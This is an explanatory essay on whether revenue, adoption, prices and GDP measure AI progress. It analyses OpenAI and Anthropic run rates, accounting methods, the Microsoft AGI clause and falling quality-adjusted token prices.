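# Revenue, adoption and economic value as measures of AI progress

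## Why measure AI progress by its economic effects?

Economic measures of AI progress are figures for the money AI earns, the people and firms that use it, and the output it adds to an economy. Investors, journalists and governments cite them alongside test scores as evidence of how far the technology has come. This evidence is indirect, because people usually want to know about capability, meaning what an AI system can do when someone runs it well, whether or not anyone pays for it or uses it. Revenue and growth statistics depend on capability but also on much else, so the question for each is how much a change in the figure shows about a change in capability.

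People measure AI progress in money partly because AI capability has no agreed unit. Two engineers who measure the same engine's power in watts will get about the same number. AI researchers mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks saturate, meaning that once the best models score near the maximum, even a much more able model can't score visibly higher. Scores on different tests also can't be meaningfully added, because ten more points on a mathematics exam and ten more on a translation test aren't comparable gains. Even within one test, going from 50 to 60 percent may be far easier than going from 85 to 95. Statisticians can fit many tests to a single scale, which gives a useful ranking, but a unit on that scale still has no meaning outside those tests.

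Revenue avoids some of the problems with test scores. A law firm that pays for document search and a programmer who pays for a coding assistant are buying different abilities, but their payments can be added together in dollars. Buyers also spend their own money, so they have a reason to care whether the product works. A developer can raise a model's score on a known test by training it on similar problems, without improving its general ability. It is harder to train a model to win renewals from customers it does not help, though not impossible, since discounts and good marketing also bring in customers.

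In *An update on AI's most important number*, Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026) of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, treat revenue as a "real-world handle" on how useful current models are. Customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, almost ten billion dollars a month. The main reason for caution is that revenue also rises with diffusion, the spread of an existing technology through an economy. If model progress stopped tomorrow, they argue, revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while as more people took up existing models. Total revenue alone therefore doesn't show how much growth comes from better models and how much from diffusion.

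### Inputs and outputs

An input measure counts what goes into AI, such as chips, money or researchers, and an output measure counts the resulting abilities, use or value. Data-centre spending is an input, although people often cite it as a sign of how well AI is doing. Amazon expected about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026 and Microsoft $175 billion, according to Lu Hanzhi (2026), in *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. At best, such spending shows what executives expect AI to be worth. About two-thirds of Microsoft's spending typically goes on short-lived assets, mainly processors. If a company trains a disappointing model on those processors, the spending figure stays the same, and if engineers learn to train an equally good model on half as many, spending can fall with no loss of capability.

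The same payment can look like an output in one company's accounts and an input in another's. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI generated $10 billion of revenue for Microsoft in the quarter that ended on September 30, 2026, about 11 percent of Microsoft's total. This is AI income for Microsoft but a cost for OpenAI, partly for the computing power its models need. Microsoft's income from OpenAI also includes a share of OpenAI's own revenue, as Lu notes, so adding the two companies' AI revenues together counts some of the same dollars twice.

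Investments between suppliers and customers also make revenue harder to interpret. In April 2026 Amazon announced a $5 billion investment in Anthropic, with up to $20 billion more to follow, and Anthropic committed to spending at least $100 billion on Amazon's cloud technology over ten years. Amazon's own money may therefore be funding some of the demand for its data centres.

Inputs and outputs also reinforce each other. In the loop that You and Bye describe, better AI brings in revenue, revenue pays for more computing power, and computing power produces better AI. Measures of the two will tend to rise together while the loop continues, which makes it easy to mistake one for the other.

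### From capability to GDP

Capability reaches the economic statistics through a chain: capability, released product, adoption, spending, changed work, productivity, GDP. The signal can weaken at every link.

1. **Capability to released product.** A company may keep a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable in existence at the time, for its own use or hold it back as unsafe.
2. **Released product to adoption.** People may not know what the product can do, or their employer may forbid it.
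3. **Adoption to spending.** Many users pay nothing, and competition can push prices down while the models improve.
4. **Spending to changed work.** A firm can buy subscriptions that its staff seldom open.
5. **Changed work to productivity.** Workers may spend the time they save on checking the AI's output, or on waiting for a slower step elsewhere in the process.
6. **Productivity to GDP.** A large gain in one industry is a small gain in a national total, and statisticians may miss improvements in quality.

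OpenAI's early history illustrates the first two links. GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, remained a niche product and brought in at most tens of millions of dollars a year, by You and Bye's account. In late 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which let people use a model through a simple chat window, and the company's revenue reached an annual rate of $1 billion in 2023. Revenue grew much more than the models' ability could plausibly have improved over those months, though part of the growth was due to GPT-4, a considerably stronger model released in 2023.

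The gap between what AI models can do and what people do with them can persist after people have adopted a product. OpenAI's *AI for human agency* calls this gap a "capability overhang" and reports that the typical power user of ChatGPT consumes seven times as much computing power as the typical user. OpenAI has a commercial interest in closing the gap, and more computing power is not the same as more value. Still, two people who both count as users can make very different use of the same model.

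A model can greatly speed up a task and still barely raise national productivity. Suppose that a model halves the time a task takes, and that the task fills 10 percent of working hours in some industry. A worker who uses the model saves 5 percent of their working time. If half of the workers use it, the industry saves 2.5 percent of its hours, and its output per hour rises by about 2.6 percent, provided workers don't waste the time they save. If the industry makes up a tenth of the economy, national productivity rises by about a quarter of one percent.

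Now suppose a better model does the whole task on its own. If the same half of the workers use it, the industry saves 5 percent of its hours. But it would save just as much if the old model never improved and the other half of the workers started using it. An economist who had only the productivity figure could not tell which had happened.

### What the measures are

AI use can be measured by its adoption rate and its intensity. The adoption rate is the share of people or firms that use AI at all, by a stated definition and over a stated period. Intensity is how much those users do with it, measured for example in hours, share of tasks or tokens, the small units of text that models process and generate and by which companies price their use. AI companies tend to publish counts of active users, the distinct people who use a product in a given week or month. Epoch AI, which keeps a database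 of such figures, warns that a company's count can vary by product and that no data point is completely reliable.

Companies can report revenue in several ways. Recognised revenue is what a company books for a past period under accounting rules. Headline figures are more often run rates, which scale recent revenue up to a year. A company with $2 billion of revenue last month has a run rate of $24 billion, even if it has been operating for less than a year. When a company sells through a reseller, gross booking counts the customer's full payment as revenue, while net booking counts only what is left after the reseller's share.

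Price changes make these totals harder to interpret. The quality-adjusted price is the price of a fixed level of performance, rather than of whatever product is on sale. The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. If the elasticity is below one, a price cut reduces total spending even though customers use more.

Spending also leaves out consumer surplus, the value users get beyond the price they pay. Someone who would have paid up to $50 a month for a $20 subscription gets $30 a month in surplus. For free products, economists often ask instead about willingness to accept (WTA), the smallest payment for which a user would give up the product for a stated time.

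Across a whole economy, labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that measured labour and capital do not explain, and economists treat it as a rough sign of better technology and methods. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services that an economy produces in a period. Because GDP counts only final products, it directly includes a household's chatbot subscription but not an insurer's, which is normally a cost of producing insurance. A new data centre adds to GDP as investment, apart from its imported chips and other parts, so heavy spending on inputs can raise GDP before anyone has done anything useful with the models.

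Each of these measures has a deployment lag, which is the time between a capability existing and its effect appearing in that measure. The lag tends to be longer for measures further down the chain.

### Defining AGI by money

For some years, the choice of an economic measure had contractual consequences. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a standard of capability in which economic value only determines which tasks count, so a system could meet it without earning any money.

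The definition doesn't specify whether "most" work means most tasks, most jobs or most wages, and these would give different answers if AI mastered many low-paid tasks before a few highly paid ones. What counts as economically valuable may also change, because once machines do a task cheaply its market value falls, and the work that remains valuable is increasingly what humans still do better. The definition also excludes abilities that nobody pays for, such as caring for a relative or deceiving an evaluator, even though the latter matters a great deal for safety.

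The wording gained legal force through OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, its largest early backer. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The companies' 2019 contract, made public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, repeats the charter's definition almost word for word, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). The clause gave OpenAI a reason to interpret the vague definition loosely and Microsoft a reason to interpret it strictly.

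A later agreement, from 2023, reportedly added a profit threshold. Willison quotes a December 2024 report by The Information, based on documents OpenAI gave to investors. Under the agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems with the "ability to generate" the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* presents this as a condition in addition to outperforming humans at most commercially valuable work. The figure came from the investors' terms, not from a theory of intelligence. Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target of similar size, a $92 billion return on its early investments, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026).

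A profit test measures what a system's owners keep after costs. Cheap electricity and a lack of competitors raise that amount, while heavy spending on the next model lowers it. Of two companies with equally good models, one could pass the test and the other fail because the first has no rivals and the second has five. The test also leaves out any value users get beyond what they pay, and any ability the company decides not to sell. According to The Decoder, OpenAI was losing money when The Information published its report and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. Its actual profit would therefore have been a poor guide to how good its models were.

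Profit can also overstate a company's AI progress. According to Lu, Amazon booked $53.4 billion of pre-tax non-operating income in the second quarter of 2026, mainly from its stake in Anthropic. Amazon could have made that gain without improving its own models.

The words "ability to generate" reduce some of these problems, since a system might qualify before it makes the money. But then somebody has to judge a forecast of profits, and the test loses the objectivity that made a dollar figure attractive.

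In October 2025 the companies agreed instead that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI, and that OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so (OpenAI, 2025). They disclosed neither the panel's members nor its criteria, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*. By then OpenAI had also written that it saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, which fits badly with a contract that depends on a single event. The Decoder also reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had already called self-awarded AGI milestones "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

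Under the terms in force since April 27, 2026, OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI mentioned neither AGI nor the panel in the announcement, and Willison concludes that the clause is dead. The charter still defines AGI, but the payments now depend on a date and a cap, which both companies can check without agreeing on what AI can do.

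## What does an AI company's revenue measure?

According to You and Bye, the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic was about $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August 2026. It roughly tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. In the first months of 2026, it grew at a pace that would multiply it by 7.5 over a full year.

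Growth has slowed since then. Anthropic's run rate was about $81 billion on October 31 (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*). OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Forlini (2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). The two total $131 billion, a quarter more than in August. If that increase took three to four months, the total would multiply by about 1.9 to 2.4 in a year at the same pace. Anthropic's figure is a month older than OpenAI's, so the true total in early December was probably a little higher.

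### Gross and net booking

In autumn 2026, reports of OpenAI's annualized revenue differed by $20 billion. On September 29, the Axios article *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) put it at almost $70 billion. Nine days later, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) corrected the figure to $50 billion. The higher figure came from information OpenAI had shared with investors, who wanted a number they could compare with Anthropic's.

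Anthropic books sales through cloud providers gross and lists the provider's cut as a sales and marketing expense, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. OpenAI books certain partner sales net. If a customer pays $100 through a cloud provider that keeps $20, revenue is $100 under Anthropic's method and $80 under OpenAI's, though the lab keeps $80 either way. Both methods comply with GAAP, the standard US accounting rules. Accounting professor Francine McKenna told Mills that the difference depends on how each company sees its role in the sale, including who controls the customer relationship and who has to deliver the product.

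The choice of accounting method greatly affects comparisons. At the end of September, Anthropic led by about $71 billion to $50 billion when each company used its own method. By Anthropic's method, the two were about level, at $71 billion and almost $70 billion. Nearly all of the gap in the first pair of figures came from accounting, so it was not good evidence that Anthropic had much better models.

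The combined series mixes gross and net revenue, as You and Bye acknowledge. Converting OpenAI's figure to gross revenue would raise the end-of-September total from about $121 billion to about $141 billion. The mix distorts growth rates less than levels, as long as neither company changes its method and the share of sales made through cloud providers stays about the same. The best single figure for OpenAI is $50 billion, because it is net, like OpenAI's earlier run rates in the series.

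### How a run rate is built

Until late 2026, outsiders knew about both companies' revenue mainly through leaks and executives' remarks. On October 26 Anthropic published Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. It filed Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on November 2 and a second amendment on November 10. As Ehsan explains, the company calculates its run rate like this:

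run rate = 13 × (usage fees over the last 28 days) + 12 × (monthly subscription fees)

Multiplying 28 days of usage fees by 13 gives roughly a year's worth, because 13 periods of 28 days make 364 days. Businesses that pay by usage provided about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). If that split still held in October, a run rate of $81 billion would correspond to about $5 billion of usage fees in 28 days and $1.3 billion of monthly subscriptions. Every extra $100 million of usage fees in the 28-day window adds $1.3 billion to the run rate.

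Anthropic warns that its run-rate revenue figure isn't GAAP revenue or a forecast and relies on internal data that no outside party has verified, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Holidays can also affect the figure, and it can include fees from customers whom Anthropic later finds to have broken its usage policies.

OpenAI gives less detail. According to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), it adds revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of usage, based on recent data. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates the figure. Companies in general may annualize revenue from a quarter, a month or even a single day.

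*Data on AI Companies* (You, Croxton and colleagues, 2025), the documentation for Epoch AI's database, distinguishes annual recurring revenue, which extrapolates only recurring or predictable income, from annualised revenue, which extrapolates all income from a period shorter than a year. Journalists often treat the two as the same. The September Axios article, for example, used both terms for the same $70 billion.

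### Run rate and recognised revenue

The filing also gives recognised revenue, which is a better guide to what customers have paid for. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* that Anthropic booked $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.585 billion in 2025. In the first half of 2026 it booked $16.286 billion, against $1.163 billion a year earlier. Citing the first amendment to the filing, Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that third-quarter revenue was $16.956 billion, up from $1.382 billion.

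These totals are much smaller than the run rates in headlines. Anthropic ended 2025 with a run rate of $9 billion but booked about half that during the year. In the twelve months to September 30, 2026, it booked $35.3 billion, while its run rate on the last day was about $71 billion.

Fast growth alone produces most of this gap. Let R be the run rate at the end of a year and G the factor by which it grew over that year. If growth was steady, the run rate t years before the end was R × G^(−t). Adding up revenue over the whole year means integrating that expression from t = 0 to t = 1, which gives

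trailing-year revenue = R × (1 − 1/G) / ln G

For a mature company that grows 20 percent a year, G is 1.2 and trailing revenue is 91 percent of the run rate, so it makes little difference which one a journalist quotes. At G = 3 trailing revenue is 61 percent of the run rate, and at G = 10 it is 39 percent. If two companies have the same run rate, the faster-growing one has therefore sold less over the past year, sometimes much less.

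Anthropic's run rate went from about $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, so G was 9. The formula gives $9 billion × 0.405, or about $3.6 billion. Actual revenue was $4.6 billion, about a quarter more, mainly because growth wasn't steady. The run rate rose early in the year, which left more months at the higher level. With steady growth, Anthropic would have booked about $580 million in the second quarter, but it booked $787 million.

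The same arithmetic applies to a quarter, but the gap is much smaller because revenue grows less in three months. In the table, revenue for the last quarter of 2025 is the annual total minus the other three quarters.

| Quarter | Recognised revenue | Annualised (× 4) | Run rate reported at about that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | $2.0bn | $8.2bn | $9bn, end of December |
| Q1 2026 | $4.7bn | $18.9bn | more than $27bn, end of March |
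| Q2 2026 | $11.6bn | $46.2bn | $47bn, May |
| Q3 2026 | $17.0bn | $67.8bn | about $71bn, September 30 |

The gap between run rate and recognised revenue is widest in the first quarter of 2026, when Anthropic's run rate more than tripled. By the third quarter it had almost closed. Recognised revenue rose 47 percent from the second quarter to the third, but most of that increase reflected growth before July. Third-quarter sales averaged $67.8 billion a year and the closing run rate was $71 billion, so the run rate can have risen only about 10 percent during the quarter. Growth had already slowed, and then in October the run rate jumped about 14 percent in one month. Recognised revenue is more reliable than run rate but less current, so the two can give opposite impressions near a turning point.

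### How good were the estimates?

Anthropic's filing lets us check the press reports and trackers that people relied on before it, and the press figures were accurate. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a newsletter published while the filing was still confidential, gave revenue of $4.8 billion for the first quarter of 2026, and the actual figure was $4.731 billion. For the third quarter, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, cited a Bloomberg figure of $16.8 billion, less than 1 percent below what Anthropic reported a few days later. The $47 billion run rate that Fortune (2026) gave for May also fits second-quarter revenue closely.

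The early years were harder for Epoch AI to estimate because it had only a handful of reports. It fitted exponential curves to them and added up the monthly revenue, allowing for errors of about 30 percent in each reported figure. A crude version of this method uses just two leaked run rates for Anthropic from Epoch's data, $100 million in October 2023 and $875 million in January 2025. They imply that revenue grew by a factor of 5.5 per year and came to about $420 million in 2024. The true figure was $386 million, so the estimate was within 10 percent.

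Epoch AI had no usable sales figures for Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, so it estimated its sales from web visits and app downloads. The results differed from other public estimates by 48 to 85 percent, compared with at most 15 percent for OpenAI and Anthropic. Industry totals are only as reliable as their estimates for the large groups that don't report AI sales separately.

OpenAI has published no prospectus, but the revenue it reported to investors is consistent with a run rate of $50 billion at the end of the third quarter of 2026, and not with one of $70 billion. OpenAI told investors that it had booked $10 billion that quarter, nearly 50 percent more than in the second, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. That is an average rate of $40 billion a year. Assuming steady growth during the quarter, a run rate that ended at $50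 billion would have started at about $32 billion, which is plausible. One that ended at $70 billion would have started at about $20 billion. But second-quarter revenue was already running at about $27 billion a year, so revenue would have had to fall sharply before more than tripling in three months.

### Counting the same dollar twice

A dollar spent on AI can count as revenue at four companies. Suppose a law firm pays $100 for a research assistant. The company that makes the assistant pays $60 to an AI lab for the model, the lab pays $30 to a cloud provider for computing power, and the provider spends $15 on chips. Together, the four sellers report $205 of AI revenue, although the law firm spent $100. To get the right total, an analyst can count only sales to final customers, or subtract from each company's revenue what it paid to the others.

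The overlap is large. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's computing costs were 48 percent of its revenue, so almost half of its revenue was also revenue for its suppliers. The overlap is larger for OpenAI. Bishop puts Microsoft's third-quarter revenue from OpenAI at $10 billion, about as much as OpenAI's entire revenue for that quarter. Adding the two gives $20 billion of AI revenue, although OpenAI's customers paid it about $10 billion.

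Some companies also occupy two places in the chain. Rijo points out that Google and Amazon both supply Anthropic with computing power and resell its models. Both also own stakes in Anthropic, and Ehsan notes that some of Google's investment, like Amazon's, comes back as cloud spending. Timing is another problem because cloud providers buy chips years before customers have paid for all the work those chips will do. In a boom, chip sales can therefore far exceed spending on AI services.

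Exponential View, a technology research group, has tried to remove the duplicates. You and Bye cite its estimate of about $175 billion a year for the whole generative AI industry as of June 2026. This estimate is better for comparing AI with the rest of the economy. The lab series is better for following growth, because it comes from two companies whose numbers outsiders can partly check. According to You and Bye, every other company dedicated to developing models had a run rate below $1 billion in late 2025 or 2026.

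### The buyer's side

Statistics on what businesses spend on AI mostly record the same transactions as AI companies' revenue, but from the buyer's side. If a survey finds that corporate AI budgets doubled in the same year that the labs' revenue doubled, the two findings amount to one piece of evidence. Budget totals can exceed the labs' sales without contradicting them, because a firm may include spending on consultants, staff or its own hardware.

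By September 30, 2026, more than 11,900 customers had each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over twelve months, up from just over 950 a year earlier, according to EconoTimes. Of these, more than 1,900 had passed $1 million and about 250 had passed $10 million. Even if every customer had spent only the minimum for its group, together they would account for $5.2 billion of the year's $35.3 billion in revenue, and the real share is probably much higher. Anthropic's growth therefore can't come from a few enormous contracts alone, though the counts don't show how much the largest customers spend.

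### Does revenue show that the models are useful?

A company can sell a lot of a poor product by pricing it below cost, but Anthropic's accounts give little sign that it did so. In the first half of 2026, its customers paid well above the cost of running its models. Kahn reports that it spent $2.4 billion on serving their tokens, or about 15 cents for each dollar of revenue. That excludes the cloud providers' cut, which Anthropic books elsewhere, but the margin is wide enough to cover a large cut.

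It is less clear whether customers also pay enough to fund the development of new models. Anthropic spent another $9.7 billion in the same six months on computing for research and development. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic attributes the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing power under short-term commitments and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Prices about 3 percent higher would have covered the loss if no customer had cut back.

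The gap is far larger at OpenAI. Landymore reports an operating loss of $13.5 billion for a quarter in which revenue was about $10 billion, so to break even OpenAI would have needed to more than double its prices without losing any sales. Investors are therefore paying for more than half of the company's operating costs, and nobody knows how many customers would stay if prices rose enough to cover them all. The loss doesn't prove that OpenAI sells its services below the cost of running them, since research and free users also cost money.

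Anthropic's position could also get worse. It has committed to spend $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, nearly all of it on computing and related infrastructure. That is about equal to its revenue run rate on that date, so at current prices its revenue will cover future costs only if sales keep growing.

#### Trial budgets and hype

Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900 percent as of September 30, 2026, according to Rijo. This measure conventionally divides what last year's customers pay now, counting those who left as zero, by what they paid then, so Anthropic's existing customers were spending on average about nine times as much as a year before. If managers were buying AI because their competitors do, from trial budgets that end when the results come in, customers should instead spend for a while and leave.

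That figure also helps to show where the growth came from. If the ratio applied to all revenue and compared the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, customers from the year before would account for about $12.4 billion of the $17.0 billion. Most of the growth would then have come from firms that already used Claude, not from companies trying AI for the first time. Diffusion could still explain this growth, though, because a firm that gives an unchanged model to nine times as many employees will also spend more.

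The case from retention has two weaknesses. Few of these customers had been buying for long, since Anthropic's revenue in 2024 was only $386 million. Many can also cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026 Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, by Kahn's account, which is about two months of sales at its July rate. Still, because most customers aren't locked in, their continued spending reflects a current judgement that the product is worth its price. But buyers can be wrong about that for a year or more, so revenue partly reflects benefits they expect but may not get.

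#### Market share

A lab's revenue depends both on how good its models are and on how they compare with its rivals' models. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter to a period when its models compared less well with rivals'. Users disliked several versions of its Opus model, he writes, while OpenAI's Astra impressed people. The positions reversed in the fourth quarter. OpenAI's revenue stopped growing, and the Wall Street Journal's sources at least partly blamed the poor reception of its latest model, GPT-6.2.

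As far as anyone has shown, neither company's models got worse in absolute terms. One early tester of GPT-6.2 quoted by Forlini "genuinely hated" parts of it and preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding, but was very impressed by its ability to operate a computer. So a model can gain an impressive new ability while its maker's revenue stays flat. The combined series partly solves this problem, because a customer who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic leaves the total roughly unchanged. But the total still falls when customers move to other companies. Google and Amazon both released well-received models in late November and early December, and any sales they take from the two labs would look like a slowdown in AI.

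#### Limited computing capacity

When a lab doesn't have enough chips to serve everyone who wants to pay, its revenue understates demand and follows the opening of data centres more closely than the quality of its models. Anthropic seems to have been in roughly this position in 2026. In the third quarter, it bought $5.0 billion of short-term computing power at significantly higher prices than it pays under multi-year contracts, which it probably wouldn't have done if it had capacity to spare.

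But capacity accounts for only part of the growth. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was 14.7 times what it had been a year earlier, while its spending on computing and infrastructure was four times as high, according to Rijo. Revenue per dollar of computing therefore rose by a factor of about 3.7. In *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, Tully (2026) reports that it rose from below $1 at the end of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Better models may well have contributed, since people pay more for an hour of a chip's time when the model does more for them. Cheaper chips, more efficient software, fewer idle machines or a smaller share of computing for research could also have contributed, and the accounts don't separate these causes.

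After these tests, hype and subsidy look like poor explanations of Anthropic's growth, though subsidy may still explain some of OpenAI's. Revenue is then good evidence that existing models do work people will pay for repeatedly, but much weaker evidence of how fast the models are improving. You and Bye read the growth of 2026 as a sign that AI became substantially more useful within months, which they link to coding agents crossing a threshold of usefulness in late 2025. That is a reasonable reading of a jump from $30 billion to $105 billion. The slower growth since August doesn't show that AI progress slowed, because a poorly received release and a shift towards other suppliers would slow revenue growth even if capability kept rising at the same speed.

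### What revenue leaves out

Revenue covers only what a company sells, and some of the most important uses of AI involve no sale. Google uses its models to write the summaries at the top of its search results, which may bring in more advertising without any customer paying for AI. Epoch AI excludes this kind of value from its estimates and warns that, for Google DeepMind, it might be much larger than sales to outside customers. Meta may likewise gain a lot from using models in its own products while earning little from selling them. It also lets people download its Llama models and run them on their own machines without paying Meta.

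Some revenue is only loosely connected to what the models can do. OpenAI says that its advertising business is "scaling rapidly". Advertisers pay for the attention of ChatGPT's users, so this income depends on audience size and demand for advertising. Anthropic sells no advertising, so its revenue is more directly a payment for what its models do.

An AI company's revenue doesn't include the value of models it hasn't released, however capable they are, or of the work its models do for the company itself. The value left out may be growing. Anthropic disclosed in its first amendment that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", Rijo reports. If AI speeds up Anthropic's research that much, the company will record the computing power as a cost, and no revenue will appear until customers pay for the resulting models.

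## How can falling prices hide gains in capability?

Revenue is price multiplied by quantity, so a company can do more work for its customers every year and still take in less money. Whether a price cut raises or lowers revenue depends on the price elasticity of demand, written here as e. If the elasticity is the same at every price, the quantity sold is

Q = A × p^(−e)

where p is the price and A stands for everything else that affects demand, such as the number of potential customers and the quality of the product. Multiplying by the price gives revenue:

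R = p × Q = A × p^(1 − e)

If e is below 1, the exponent is positive and revenue falls when the price falls. If e is exactly 1, revenue is the same at any price. If e is above 1, a price cut increases use enough to raise revenue.

Suppose the price of a fixed ability, such as translating a page to a given standard, falls 40-fold, and people respond by having 20 times as many pages translated. Revenue halves, although the models do twenty times as much work. The elasticity in this example is ln 20 / ln 40, or about 0.81. The same 40-fold price cut has very different effects at other elasticities:

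| Elasticity | Use is multiplied by | Revenue is multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.3 | 0.16 |
| 0.81 | 20 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 40 | 1 |
| 1.11 | 60 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 253 | 6.3 |

Commentators often assume that AI is in the lower part of this table. They cite William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal after steam engines became more efficient. Fortune (2026) reports that one economist uses this "Jevons paradox" to explain why the cost of AI will keep rising even though tokens have become much cheaper.

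The best available estimate gives that view little support, at least in the short run. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. They compared companies that host the same open model (one that anyone may download and run), so differences in price could not reflect differences in the model. A host whose price was 1 percent lower processed about 1.1 percent more tokens.

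That looks like an elasticity just above 1, but many of those extra tokens didn't add to total use, because the customers would otherwise have bought them from another host. The elasticity for the whole market must be lower. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper hosts automatically, so part of the response doesn't reflect customers' decisions. The long-run elasticity could still be well above 1, as Demirer and colleagues acknowledge, because firms need time to find uses for cheap models.

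AI labs' revenue grew while prices fell, but this doesn't prove that e is above 1, because better models and new customers also increased A. A large enough increase in A can raise revenue even if e is 0.5. By the same formula, revenue can stay flat while the work that models do increases greatly.

### The price of a fixed level of performance

Researchers estimate quality-adjusted prices to separate cheaper AI from better AI. The simplest method is to choose a benchmark score and track the price of the cheapest model that reaches it. Appenzeller (2024) used this method in *Welcome to LLMflation*, a post for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, to argue that prices fall tenfold a year. In November 2021, GPT-3 was the only publicly available model that scored 42 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and it cost $60 per million tokens. Three years later, a small open model reached the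 same score for 6 cents per million tokens.

In 2025, Epoch AI applied the method more systematically, using six benchmarks covering general knowledge, science, mathematics, coding and people's preferences between chatbots. Whenever a model set a new record on a benchmark, its score became a threshold. The researchers then went through later models in order of release and kept each one that met the threshold at a lower price than any before it. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of those prices over time and used its slope to calculate the rate of decline.

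For example, the original GPT-4 scored 33 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, and cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. A year later, Claude 3 Haiku matched that score for 50 cents, and by December 2024 Microsoft's Phi 4 could beat it for 12 cents. The fitted line has the price falling by a factor of 40 a year, while comparing only the first and last prices in the same data gives a factor of about 27.

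Across all the thresholds, prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50. The fastest declines began after January 2024, and Epoch AI was unsure whether they would last. Part of the fall may come from developers training small, cheap models on benchmark-like problems, which makes the price of reaching a given score fall faster than the price of the ability the score is meant to measure.

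Later estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. A 2026 report for Epoch AI by Emberson and Roodman found that it had fallen by a factor of 13 each year since 2023. Their report measured the cost of completing tasks rather than the price of tokens, and used the cheapest way to reach each level of performance.

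These rates do not directly show how fast frontier models improve. A lower price can come from more efficient models and chips, but also from thinner profit margins. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek charged 55 cents per million input tokens for its R1 reasoning model, while OpenAI charged $15 for o1. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, takes this gap as a sign that the high price of reasoning models reflected market power rather than cost. Epoch AI found no clear evidence that shrinking margins explain the general decline in prices, but it did not model the causes.

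### Why the average price paid stayed about the same

Demirer and colleagues report that the price of a model about as good as GPT-4, the best model of 2023, fell roughly 1,000-fold in two years. But they also report that the average price OpenRouter's customers paid was fairly stable in 2025, at about $1 per million input tokens and $2 to $4 per million output tokens.

The price of a given level of capability can fall while spending stays the same, because customers switch to better models. A developer might pay $3 per million tokens for the best model available. Two years later, an equally good model costs a third of a cent, but the developer has moved to a much better one that also costs $3. If the developer uses as many tokens as before, the monthly bill is unchanged, and neither the price nor the revenue reflects the improvement in quality.

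The OpenRouter data fit this explanation. In January 2025, the median token that customers bought came from a model scoring 0.30 on an index of benchmark performance. At the end of the year, it came from a model scoring 0.44. AI companies seldom change the price of a closed model after launch, and they often price its successor the same. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet, for instance, had nearly identical prices. The pattern is old, even at the top of the market. Appenzeller noted in late 2024 that OpenAI's leading model then cost $60 per million output tokens, the same as GPT-3 at launch.

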